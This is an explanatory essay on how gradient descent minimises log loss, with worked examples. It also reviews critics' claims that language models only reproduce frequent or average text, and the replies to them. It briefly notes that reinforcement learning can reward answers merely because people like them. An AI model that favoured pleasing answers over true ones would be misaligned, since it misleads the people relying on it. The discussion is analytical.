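# Gradient descent as a search for locally probable models: what it optimises and whether it can yield understanding

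## What happens when a neural network is trained by gradient descent?

Gradient descent is a method for reducing a number in small steps. Engineers use it to train neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots, image recognisers and translation systems. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent changes them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit a body of data. At each step, a computer works out which small change to the weights would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and starts again. Any ability the network acquires, such as recognising a cat or continuing a sentence, comes from many repetitions of this step rather than from instructions someone wrote for the task.

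*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of training: an architecture (the fixed plan of the network), a dataset, an objective to minimise, and a rule for updating the weights. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote the whole procedure for a small language model in 200 lines of ordinary Python. He considers everything that larger systems add to be "just efficiency".

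### The network and its weights

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs other numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, builds a tiny network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is the 784 brightness values of a 28 by 28 pixel image. Each of the four units in the first layer has its own adjustable weight for every pixel. The unit multiplies each brightness value by the matching weight, adds up the products and one more adjustable number, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. Four more units do the same with those four outputs, and a last layer of ten units turns the results into a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The network has 3,210 adjustable numbers in all.

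The cut-off at zero looks like a detail, but without some such bend the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and stacking them would gain nothing. With the bend in place, different settings of the same 3,210 numbers give very different functions, most of them useless. Training is the search for a useful one. Hanada's network starts from random weights and ends up classifying more than 80% of the digits correctly, even though every image has to pass through a bottleneck of four numbers. (He adds that a plain model with no middle layers at all reaches about 90%, so the example is about how much a very small network can do and not about how to read digits well.)

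### Loss, gradient and step size

A network with a single weight, *w*, is enough to show a step of gradient descent. The input is 3, the output is 3 × *w*, and the right answer is 10. The loss is the square of the difference between the output and the right answer. If *w* is 2, the output is 6 and the loss is 16.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The weight affects the output, and the output affects the loss through the gap, so the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient as the product of two rates. The output rises three times as much as *w* does, and the loss changes at a rate of 2 × (6 − 10) = −8 as the output rises. The gradient is therefore 3 × (−8) = −24. Raising *w* by 0.01, to 2.01, lowers the loss by about 0.24, to 15.76, which matches this gradient.

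The update rule subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a step size:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves to 2.24 and the loss falls from 16 to about 10.8. With a step size of 0.2, the weight jumps to 6.8, the output to 20.4, and the loss to 108. Both steps go in the right direction, but the gradient gives the slope only at the current weight, so a large step can overshoot the minimum and end at a higher loss. Hanada compares the procedure to finding low ground in complete darkness by letting a ball roll a short way, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball may come to rest in a local minimum, a low point that is not the lowest overall.

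Real networks have many weights and layers, so the gradient is a long list with one rate of change for each weight. One could compute the list by nudging every weight in turn and running the network again each time, but a million weights would need about a million runs for a single step. Backpropagation avoids this by applying the chain rule from the output end. It finds how the loss depends on the last layer, uses that result to find how the loss depends on the layer before, and so on back to the input, so that no rate is worked out twice. One forward run and one backward pass give the whole list. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the method for networks of this kind, and Hanada's comparison of the computation required shows why nobody trains large networks without it.

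Training aims to reduce the average loss over all the training data, but computing that average for every step would be far too slow. The standard solution is to draw a random batch of examples, compute the gradient on those alone, take a step, and then draw another batch. Each step goes in a slightly wrong direction, but the errors largely cancel over many steps.

The randomness can even help. If several dog photographs in a collection show huskies in snow, the weights may settle on a rule that treats snow as a sign of a dog. Hanada points out that this rule doesn't reduce the error on a batch without those photographs, so the weights can move away from it.

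### Likelihood and log loss

A squared gap is a suitable loss when the right answer is a number. A network that predicts words produces a probability for each possible word, so it needs a loss that compares those probabilities with the word that actually appeared. The usual one comes from statistics.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 17 heads. If the probability of heads on each toss is *p*, the probability of that result is 1140 × *p*^17 × (1 − *p*)^3. When the result is known and *p* is not, statisticians call this formula the likelihood of *p*. The likelihood is about 0.001 for a fair coin and reaches its maximum of about 0.243 at *p* = 0.85, the observed share of heads. Hanada notes that picking the value with the greatest likelihood is "merely our choice and not a mathematical theorem". Values between roughly 0.7 and 0.95 also have fairly high likelihoods, and a Bayesian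 would want to know how plausible each was before the first toss.

For a network, the data are thousands or billions of separate outcomes, and the likelihood of a setting of the weights is the product of the probabilities the network gave to those outcomes. A product of so many small numbers is unmanageable, so training uses its negative logarithm, which is a sum. Each outcome contributes the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.69 for one half, 2.30 for one tenth and 4.61 for one hundredth. The average of these contributions is the log loss, or cross-entropy loss.

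Minimising log loss is therefore the same task as maximising likelihood. A logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the weights that give the largest product of probabilities also give the largest sum of logarithms. The minus sign turns the largest sum into the smallest, and dividing by the number of examples doesn't change which weights are best. Fokoué (2025), in *No Intelligence Without Statistics*, emphasises this identity. He traces the objective to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1922 and the method of noisy steps to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951. He treats backpropagation as a way to compute, for a complicated model, an estimate that statisticians had defined long before. He is right about the objective, but the identity does not establish what sort of function the trained weights compute.

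### An example: "the sky is"

In a toy example, ten texts contain the words "the sky is", followed by "blue" in six, "grey" in three and "falling" in one. A minimal model holds one adjustable score for each of these three words. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Equal scores therefore give each word a probability of 1/3, and the log loss is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.099.

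The gradient takes a very simple form. With *a* for the scores, the average loss over the ten texts works out as

log(*e*^*a*(blue) + *e*^*a*(grey) + *e*^*a*(falling)) − 0.6 *a*(blue) − 0.3 *a*(grey) − 0.1 *a*(falling)

When the score of "blue" rises a little, the first term of the loss rises at a rate equal to the model's current probability for "blue", and the rest falls at a rate of 0.6, the share of texts in which "blue" occurred. The gradient for each score is therefore the predicted probability minus the observed share. At the start that is 0.333 − 0.6 = −0.267 for "blue", 0.033 for "grey" and 0.233 for "falling". A step of size 1 subtracts these from the scores, which become 0.267, −0.033 and −0.233. The softmax turns the new scores into probabilities of about 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, and the loss drops to 0.993. The next step repeats the calculation from these probabilities.

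| Steps taken | "blue" | "grey" | "falling" | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.900 |
| limit | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 |

The predicted share for "grey" dips below its observed share and then climbs back, because the prediction for "blue" rises faster than the one for "falling" drops. The steps also get shorter automatically, because the differences between the predicted and observed shares shrink as training proceeds, and the gradient is zero in the limit where they match.

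The likelihood rises during training. At the start, the model gives these ten continuations, in the order they came, a probability of 1 in 59,049. After one step the probability is about 1 in 20,600, and at the limit it is about 1 in 7,900.

No setting of the scores gets the loss below 0.898. Hanada proves that, in general, log loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, and that the excess over this minimum measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The minimum comes from the data, where the same three words led to three different continuations, so even someone who knew the exact shares could not tell which one would come next. At the limit, the model still gives "falling" a probability of one in ten, whereas some other losses would make it settle on a single answer.

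### From three words to a language model

A language model does the same thing with more words, and a neural network computes the scores. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in the tokens so far and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. The smallest of the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and 1.08 billion weights, and the largest has 379 billion weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) says Kimi K3 was the largest model with public weights when it came out in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for any one token.

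*Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens of text. Batch sizes range from about a million tokens in the small research models of *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) to 50 and 75 million in the large runs of *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). At 50 million tokens a batch, training on 12.5 trillion tokens would take 250,000 steps.

Most developers use a refinement of the basic update rule, such as AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight to the recent history of its gradients, or Muon, which evens out the update across a block of weights. Both are used to lower the same log loss, but they can differ in how much computation they need. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites a result in which Muon reached the same final loss as AdamW with about 52% of the computation.

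*T-MUON* (2026) reports a series of runs with Muon in which the loss on held-out text ended at 3.02 for a model with 60 million weights and at 2.25 for one with a billion, which also had about eleven times as much training text. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely tokens that would produce the same average uncertainty, which is about 21 for the smaller model and 9 for the larger one. (For "the sky is", this number starts at 3 and ends near 2.5.) Small differences in loss matter because they add up over a text. By Hanada's formula, lowering the loss by 0.01 per token makes a passage of 1,000 tokens about 22,000 times as probable.

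In the example, each score belonged to one context and one word, so training could only reproduce a table of counts. A large language model cannot keep such a table. Most thirty-word passages occur only once in any collection, so the observed share after them is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The model has to use the same weights for every context, and each training step combines corrections from millions of positions in unrelated texts. A weight setting that lowers the loss on all of them has to rely on something the texts have in common.

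All of this describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then adjust the weights towards other targets. In preference training, they make the answers people favoured more probable than those people rejected. In reinforcement learning, they make outputs more probable when these score highly, for instance because code passes its tests, whether or not the outputs resemble anything in the data. The smallest *K2-Horizon* model, for example, was pretrained on 5.03 trillion tokens, went through a further 0.6 trillion in what its developers call mid-training, and then had alternating rounds of reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding.

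Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value in a training run. They attribute the difficulty of understanding training to the complexity of how these quantities interact. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, from the online companion to a book that warns against building superintelligent AI, says that engineers know a good deal about the process that adjusts the numbers but very little about what the finished numbers do. In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues reported that the units between input and output came to represent important features of the task that no one had specified. This leaves two questions, and a good answer to one may not help answer the other. The first is what gradient descent optimises, and whether it is fair to describe that as finding the typical case. The second is whether a network has learned, by the time its loss is low,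 which continuations are common or something about the world that the texts describe.

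## Why do critics say this reduces intelligence to finding central tendencies?

Decades before ChatGPT, critics said that neural networks merely learn statistics. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the idea that networks of simple connected units could explain the human mind. The philosopher Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, quotes their complaint that this approach "treats learning as basically a sort of statistical modeling". They argued that a learner sensitive only to frequencies would fail to pick up the systematic rules that thinking depends on. For example, someone who understands "Mary loves John" also understands "John loves Mary", even if they have never heard it said, but a tally of past sentences doesn't guarantee this ability. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that at least some learning is more like science, with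 the mind forming a hypothesis and then checking it against the evidence.

Recent critics have kept this contrast between statistics and theory, but they use it to support three different claims. The first is that a network's outputs are averages of its data. The second is that likelihood depends on how often people say something, not on whether it is true. The third is that a learner fitted to past data cannot arrive at a theory that contradicts them. These claims often appear in the same paragraph, but they need separate arguments, because a system could avoid averages and still repeat popular falsehoods, or correctly report everything that is known and never come up with anything new.

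### The claim that outputs are averages

The writer Ted Chiang wrote in *The New Yorker* that language models "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". Still Water's *Why your AI outputs feel “average”* calls that a simplification but defends it as basically correct.

The artist Hito Steyerl made a similar case about pictures in her essay *Mean Images* (2023). She asked Stable Diffusion, a program that turns text into pictures, for an image of herself. Photographs of her were among the 5.8 billion captioned images in its training data. The result was unflattering, and she took it as an approximation of how society sees her "through a filter of average internet garbage". She compares such pictures to the composites of the eugenicist Francis Galton, who in the 1880s superimposed photographs of different people to produce the face of a "criminal" or a "tubercular" type.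 (She also plays on "mean" in the sense of shabby or nasty, and much of the essay is about the badly paid workers who label and filter the data. That part of her case would survive even if she were wrong about the statistics.)

Galton's composites were blurred because they were averages. Image generators can produce sharp pictures, so they must be doing something other than averaging. Steyerl herself notes that their pictures "converge towards extreme and unattainable outliers", such as anorexic bodies. The average human body is not anorexic. Either the photographs people put online are a very skewed sample, or the program exaggerates what it finds in them, and neither is averaging.

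Her other main example doesn't fit the claim well either. In 2022, users of Dreamfusion, a program that makes three-dimensional models from text, found that its figures often had several faces pointing in different directions. She suggests this may be because the training pictures contain more faces than other parts of the body. If so, each side of the figure shows a face because that is what a picture is most likely to show, but the whole figure looks nothing like a typical head.

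For text, the most careful version of this criticism comes from the management scholar McBride (2026), who argues in *Mean Articulation Machines* that language models express the "center of gravity" of what people have written on a subject, relative to a given prompt. He admits that "mean" is a loose metaphor and that the models do not output the simple mean of their data. He says "high-frequency-biased text pattern redeployment machines" would be a more accurate name. He attributes the bias both to training, which gives more weight to frequent patterns, and to the decoder, which picks a token from the model's probabilities and usually discards the improbable ones. If 90% of the training texts say that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and 10% say Marlowe did, the usual settings will almost always produce "Shakespeare".

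Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. Training gives a continuation more probability the more often it occurs in similar contexts. (Mathematical)
2. The decoder favours the most probable continuations. (Empirical)
3. A highly probable continuation is an average of the data in the sense that matters for judging writing or art. (Philosophical)
4. Therefore the outputs are averages.

The example of "the sky is" illustrates the mathematical premise, since the predicted shares there settle at the observed ones. But all ten texts in that example began with the same words. Most longer passages occur only once, so predictions for them depend a good deal on which contexts count as similar, and log loss does not fix that in advance. Steyerl's question, "Whose mean?", is a good one for anyone who makes this argument, because the average of everything ever written about *Hamlet* is different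 from the average of the scholarly editions.

The empirical premise depends on settings that people choose. A model that matched the data in the *Hamlet* example would give Marlowe a probability of 10%. If the decoder always takes the most likely name, Marlowe never appears. If it draws names according to their probabilities, he appears in one answer in ten. Temperature is the setting that concentrates or spreads the choice. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so he appears in about one answer in 82. The model gives Marlowe the same 10% in each case, but the decoding settings determine how often a reader sees his name. How alike real models' outputs are has to be measured, as discussed later.

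McBride describes the *Hamlet* case as averaging towards a statistical centre, but the decoder returns the most common value, or mode. Names such as Shakespeare and Marlowe have no average. The next section covers which losses lead to a mean, a median or a whole distribution.

McBride gives the example of a model that combines two familiar things to produce the phrase "an orange-slice sandwich", which probably never occurred in its training data. Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, he calls this combinatorial creativity and says that models are good at it. The phrase is new, but it is also highly probable in the sense that it follows ordinary patterns of composition. Someone could still call it an average, but the word would no longer imply that the output resembles anything in particular that people have written.

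### The claim that likelihood follows frequency and not truth

David Lopez-Paz, of Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, argues in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. His main example against sufficiency is a corpus that repeats the sentence "The capital of France is Berlin". Training on it raises the probability of "Berlin", which is the correct result by the standard of maximum likelihood. McBride gives a less artificial example, the belief that ostriches bury their heads in the sand when frightened. He cites TruthfulQA, a 2022 test on which models often repeated popular falsehoods of this kind. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Felin and Holweg apply the same reasoning to true statements, arguing that a model produces them as a by-product of people having said the true thing more often.

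The argument has these steps:

1. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in its data. (Mathematical)
2. Some falsehoods are common in the available text, and some truths are rare. (Empirical)
3. Saying something often does not make it true. (Philosophical)
4. Therefore a high probability under the model does not establish that a statement is true.

This is a good argument, and hardly anyone would reject its philosophical premise. Lopez-Paz also defends a much more contested premise from the philosopher Robert Nozick, that an objective fact is one that stays the same under every admissible change of perspective. On this view, people rightly believe that Paris is the capital of France because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all say so independently. He needs this premise for his remedy, which is to look for answers that hold across many contexts, but not to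 show that a likely answer can be false.

Critics often draw a stronger conclusion, which Felin and Holweg state explicitly, that a model has no means at all of telling true from false. This also requires the empirical premise that the only evidence of a statement's truth in text is how often it is repeated, which is doubtful. A million copies of "Berlin is the capital of France" would not change the railway timetables, biographies of French presidents and news reports from Paris that a network must predict with the same weights. The network might lower its loss by tracking which statements are consistent with each other and which kinds of text repeat those that conflict with the rest. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks do this.

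Lopez-Paz is more cautious here than his paper's title suggests. He thinks large training corpora probably contain plenty of clues about the laws of nature, and he accepts maximum likelihood as a way to acquire fluency and broad knowledge, but he objects to using it as the final criterion of truth. He also warns that asking one model the same question in several ways cannot expose an error shared by its whole corpus. That would require other sources or experiments.

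His first examples against necessity are weaker than the Berlin case. He points out that improbable things happen every day, such as somebody winning the lottery or learning that they have a rare disease. But if a model gave the winning ticket one chance in ten million, that probability wasn't wrong, because it was based on what anyone could know before the draw. The same model can give the winner's name a high probability once the prompt includes a report of the result. These examples show that "improbable" doesn't mean "false", which is perhaps also a reason for caution about setting a decoder to discard improbable continuations.

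A better example from Lopez-Paz is the difference between loss and accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. At 0.51 the loss is 0.67, and at 0.49 it is 0.71. Lopez-Paz's figures imply that a model with a lower loss can give more wrong answers. Suppose that on two questions, model A gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.49, while model B gives 0.51 both times. A's average loss is 0.36 and B's is 0.67. If each model picks its more probable answer, A gets one question wrong and B gets both right.

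A whole theory can also be false and still predict well, as Newton's mechanics does within a certain range of speeds. Lopez-Paz takes this example from Nozick too. Conversely, a predictor that uses only the true causes of something can do worse on the training data than one that also uses its effects. Ash, for example, is an excellent sign that a house has burned, although it did not cause the fire. He concludes that low loss does not show that a model has learned the process behind its data. A network with no errors on sums of three-digit binary numbers may still fail when the numbers have four digits.

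### The claim that a learner fitted to the past cannot contradict it

Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. They argue that at the end of the nineteenth century, anyone who proportioned belief to evidence would have concluded that people would never fly in heavier-than-air machines. Joseph LeConte, later president of the leading American scientific association, pointed out in 1888 that no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds. The astronomer Simon Newcomb added in 1901 that the condor, far lighter than a man, was said to fly with difficulty after a large meal. Lord Kelvin declined to join an aeronautical society because he had "not the slightest molecule of faith in aerial navigation". The aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died in a flying accident in 1896. In 1903, after the scientist Samuel Langley's public failure, *The New York Times* estimated that success would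 take between one and ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's attempt.

Wilbur Wright described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". Felin and Holweg call this a data-belief asymmetry, meaning a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence or against it. They think new knowledge depends on such beliefs, because a person who holds one will look for data that nobody else has thought to collect. The Wrights divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to test wing shapes. On this account, a language model can only restate what its training data already support.

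Their argument needs four premises:

1. Training fits the model's probabilities to past data. (Mathematical)
2. Some theories that later proved right were improbable on the data of their time. (Empirical)
3. To arrive at such a theory, someone has to hold a belief that is stronger than the data justify. (Philosophical)
4. Nothing inside a trained network allows it to go beyond its data in this way. (Empirical)
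5. Therefore a trained network cannot arrive at such a theory.

The historical premise is ambiguous because "data" can mean published opinions or observations. The Wrights went against the published opinions but used observations thoroughly. LeConte recorded the weight of birds, and the Wrights recorded how birds held their wings in a turn. Others took Lilienthal's death as evidence against flight, while the Wrights studied his measurements and found that he had overestimated lift. Felin and Holweg describe all this themselves and deny that their theory makes data unimportant. But if the Wrights had better evidence, their success does not show that one should believe more than the evidence supports.

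Felin and Holweg also admit that they selected the example opportunistically, and that it is hard to tell in advance which apparently delusional beliefs will prove correct. Other inventors believed in flight just as firmly and failed. Besides this belief, the Wrights had a good way of breaking up the problem and a programme of cheap experiments.

The philosophical premise conflates believing something with acting on it, since Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's readiness to act. An inventor who gives flight one chance in fifty may still build a wind tunnel, because the tunnel is cheap and success would be very valuable. Similarly, a model can produce an idea to which it assigns a low probability, since a decoder that samples will sometimes pick improbable continuations, and a test can then separate the few that work from the rest. Felin and Holweg allow for "random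 flukes" of this kind but expect nothing more from them. A later section examines how far sampling and testing can go.

Felin and Holweg support the premise about what networks contain with a thought experiment. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything published up to then, being asked about Galileo's view that the earth goes round the sun. They say that it would call the view delusional, because texts that put the earth at the centre would vastly outnumber the others, and that it would be more likely to endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. But here they assume that the model adds up opinions, which is the point in dispute. The corpus would also contain Galileo's own observations and arguments, and a prompt could ask the model to weigh those. The thought experiment doesn't show whether the model would do so well or badly.

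McBride compares undiscovered knowledge to a ship passing far from the coast, and existing text to the ripples that reach the shore. He says it is unknown how much can eventually be inferred about the ship from the ripples, but also that inherent limits of the architecture put scientific breakthroughs out of reach for current models. Part of his evidence comes from tests of abduction, the search for the best explanation of a puzzling observation. On an early benchmark, models scored about 45% in 2020 and about 72% in 2025, against 96% for people. He suspects, perhaps rightly, that models do best on tests whose patterns were common in their training data. Still, a gap that shrinks from 51 points to 24 in five years is poor evidence of a fixed limit. Felin and Holweg concede in a footnote that future systems may reproduce the kind of reasoning they consider uniquely human. This is hard to reconcile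 with their main text, which presents the backward-looking character of these models as structural.

### The reply that prediction requires understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known reply in a 2023 interview. He agreed that pretraining teaches a model to predict, but argued that prediction is not a shallow task. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, quotes him as saying that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that a system trained to imitate people could at best match them, Sutskever disagreed. He thought that if you asked a good enough model what a person of great insight and ability would do, it might work out the answer from what it had learned about ordinary people, even if no such person exists.

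Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the reasoning in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some transcript on the internet records a student asking a physics professor a question, and the professor thinking silently before answering. To predict the answer, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what they know, and how they will apply it. If the answer is new, the model cannot look it up, so a model that predicts such answers correctly the first time they appear must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

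A professor's answer to a particular question may be highly predictable to someone who knows physics and still be very unlike the average answer on the internet. This is a strong point against the claim about averages, and it also shows why prediction shouldn't be equated with counting.

The argument is conditional, though, and nobody has a model that predicts every new answer. Everything depends on how good a model's predictions have to be before the conclusion follows. Log loss is an average over all tokens, and physics may matter for very few of them. Suppose that knowing physics helps with one token in 10,000 and raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss then falls by only about 0.0002. A model can therefore have an excellent average loss and still be poor at physics. Yudkowsky and Soares show that perfect prediction would call for something like a physicist's abilities.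 Whether a long series of small downhill steps leads to those abilities, or to a large collection of cheaper tricks, is a separate question. (So is whether the abilities, if they are there, deserve the name "understanding", which depends on definitions that come later.)

The reply also doesn't answer the argument about truth. A model good enough to predict the professor must also predict the professor's mistakes, and on another web page it must predict a crank. Its knowledge of physics helps it predict what each of them will write, but the objective doesn't reward it for preferring the professor. Sutskever suggests getting round this by prompting the model for a wise person's answer. That assumes the model can extrapolate beyond the people in its data, which Felin and Holweg deny, and in the interview he claims only that this has a good chance of working.

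Yudkowsky and Soares add that the critics are describing an older kind of system. GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 learned only to predict text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning. A chatbot may be able to predict that a dirty joke ends in a swear word and still end it differently, because its later training discouraged swearing. This weakens all three arguments where they assume that a finished model's probabilities match its data. McBride agrees that training on human judgements makes models repeat fewer common falsehoods, although he says it does not remove them. But reinforcement learning trains a model to raise a score, which can reward an answer because people like it, so whether it brings the model closer to the truth depends on what developers choose to reward.

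Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that we can't infer how a network works inside from its training objective. Evolution shaped human brains, and much of what a brain learns comes from predicting what it will perceive next. Yet a person who sees that a tiger is about to pounce is thinking about the tiger, and nobody would describe this as mere reproduction or prediction. By the same reasoning, we can't infer from the training objective that a network has a rich model of the world. To find out, someone has to look inside the network or devise tests that only such a model would pass.

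### The record of error-driven learning

Rothschild's defence rests on what gradient descent has achieved rather than on what perfect prediction would require. He describes gradient descent as gradual learning from errors and connects it to associationism, the old idea in psychology that people and animals learn by forming and adjusting associations through experience. For decades the main argument against associationism was that this mechanism is too weak. In 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers still wrote that there were "principled reasons" why connectionist models could not explain structured thinking or learning from a single example. Rothschild thinks this position is no longer plausible because networks can now converse, translate and beat people at chess and Go.

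Rothschild gives much of the credit to the researchers who found ways to turn very different problems into prediction problems with checkable answers. To train an image generator, they add a known amount of random noise to a picture and have the network predict the noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture. In chess, a player learns only at the end whether the game was won and never learns which moves were responsible, so the network learns to predict how promising a position will turn out to be, using its own estimates from later in the game as targets. Rothschild says the same basic rule, making small adjustments that reduce an error, trains the network in all these cases.

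The chess example is relevant to the claim that a fitted learner cannot contradict the past, because gradient descent does not have to fit a record of what people have done when the targets come from the program's own later estimates. Felin and Holweg have language models in mind, and their premise about past data holds for pretraining on text, but not for every use of gradient descent.

Rothschild acknowledges that the successful systems also have structure that people designed, such as the rule in image-recognition networks that every small patch of a picture is processed in the same way, so the learning rule alone does not explain their success. His conclusions about human learning apply only if AI systems turn out to be good models of it. He also says there is still room for debate about how well networks capture the systematic side of thought, the point Fodor and Pylyshyn pressed hardest.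 Good performance refutes critics who said that networks would never perform well, but it is much weaker evidence against critics who say that networks perform well by using a huge stock of patterns, because those critics expect good results on familiar problems and failures on unfamiliar ones. Rothschild himself reports a failure that supports their view. He says that even with extensive data, deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of physical systems that obey them.

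## Does minimising a loss mean predicting the average?

It depends on the loss. Suppose we want to predict a day's rainfall from five recorded days, which had 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10 millimetres. If the prediction has to be a single number and the loss is the square of the error, the best number is the mean, 3, even though none of the five days had 3 millimetres of rain. If the loss is the absolute size of the error, the best number is the median, 1. If the loss is the same for every wrong answer, however close, the best number is the mode, 0.

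| Prediction | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Log loss, the usual loss for pretraining a language model, requires the model to assign a probability to every possible amount of rain. It is lowest when the model gives 0.4 to no rain and 0.2 each to 1, 4 and 10 millimetres. These probabilities determine the mean, median and mode, but those three numbers are not enough to recover the probabilities.

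### Deriving the mean and the table

With *c* for the predicted number, the squared errors over the five days add up to

2*c*² + (*c* − 1)² + (*c* − 4)² + (*c* − 10)² = 5(*c* − 3)² + 72

The 72 does not depend on the prediction, and the other term is zero only at *c* = 3. The same algebra gives the mean for any list of numbers. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so extreme outcomes pull the prediction towards them. If 100 millimetres had fallen on the wettest day, the mean would be 21, but the median and mode would not change.

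The median minimises absolute error because moving the prediction away from 1 in either direction takes it further from three of the outcomes and closer to only two.

For log loss, let *p* be the observed share of each outcome and *q* the model's probability for it. The average loss is the sum of −*p* log *q* over the outcomes, and it splits into two parts:

average log loss = sum of −*p* log *p* + sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*)

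The first part is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the outcomes are to someone who knows the exact shares. Training cannot change it. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using *q* instead of *p*.

The divergence is never negative. For any positive number *x*, log *x* is at most *x* − 1, and the two are equal only at *x* = 1. Putting *q*/*p* in place of *x* gives

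sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) ≥ sum of *p* (1 − *q*/*p*) = sum of *p* − sum of *q* ≥ 0

The last step holds because the shares add up to 1 and the model's probabilities for the same outcomes add up to at most 1. The divergence is therefore zero only if *q* equals *p* for every outcome, so the best prediction gives each outcome a probability equal to its observed share.

In the rainfall example the entropy is 1.332. A model that gives each of the four amounts a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.386 and a divergence of 0.054. A model that gives 0.97 to no rain and 0.01 to each of the others has a loss of 2.775, more than twice the minimum, even though no rain is the most common outcome.

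### Covering every outcome or settling on a few

If a model gives zero probability to something that then happens, its log loss is infinite. If the probability is tiny, the loss is still large. If the model gave 10 millimetres a one-in-a-million chance, that outcome alone would add about 2.8 to the average loss, twice the entropy of the whole record. To get a low loss, a model has to leave some probability for every outcome that occurs.

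The reverse divergence, the sum of *q* log(*q*/*p*), has the opposite effect. It weights each outcome by the model's probability *q*, so an outcome to which the model assigns zero probability adds nothing to the sum, but the divergence is infinite if the model assigns any probability to an outcome that never happens.

Two crude models of the rainfall show the difference. The narrow model always predicts 0, while the broad model gives each whole number from 0 to 10 a probability of 1/11.

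| Model | Divergence used in training, *p* log(*p*/*q*) | Reverse divergence, *q* log(*q*/*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | infinite | 0.92 |
| Broad | 1.07 | infinite |

Log loss favours the broad model, although it puts 64% of its probability on amounts that never fell. The reverse divergence favours the narrow model, which is right about the most common outcome but leaves out the rest. These tendencies are usually called mode-covering and mode-seeking, respectively. A model that matched the table exactly would have zero divergence in both directions, so the choice of direction matters only for models that cannot match it exactly, which includes real models.

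Pretraining uses the covering direction partly because that direction needs only examples. Log loss is calculated from the probability the model assigns to each example. The reverse divergence would also require the true probability of whatever the model produced, which nobody knows for a new sentence.

Lopez-Paz counts covering as a fault. He argues that an unbounded penalty makes a model spread its probability across all plausible outcomes instead of learning a sharp rule. Whether that is bad depends on the source of the spread. If similar skies bring different amounts of rain, a spread of probabilities is correct. His objection is stronger when the spread comes from errors in the data, such as wrongly labelled pictures, which a good rule would ignore. He also describes the opposite problem, overconfidence. When each input has only one right answer, the loss keeps falling as the probability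 of that answer approaches 1, so training keeps raising the model's confidence even after it gets every training example right. Neither problem amounts to predicting an average.

Log loss also penalises wasted probability only lightly. A model that produces pure noise 99 times out of 100 and otherwise behaves like an excellent image generator still gives every real picture at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent generator gives it. Its loss is therefore higher by at most log 100, or about 4.6 per picture, while the loss for a whole picture can run into the thousands. Lopez-Paz cites 2016 work by Theis and colleagues, which found that log loss and visual quality are largely independent for images of realistic size.

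### Predictions depend on the context

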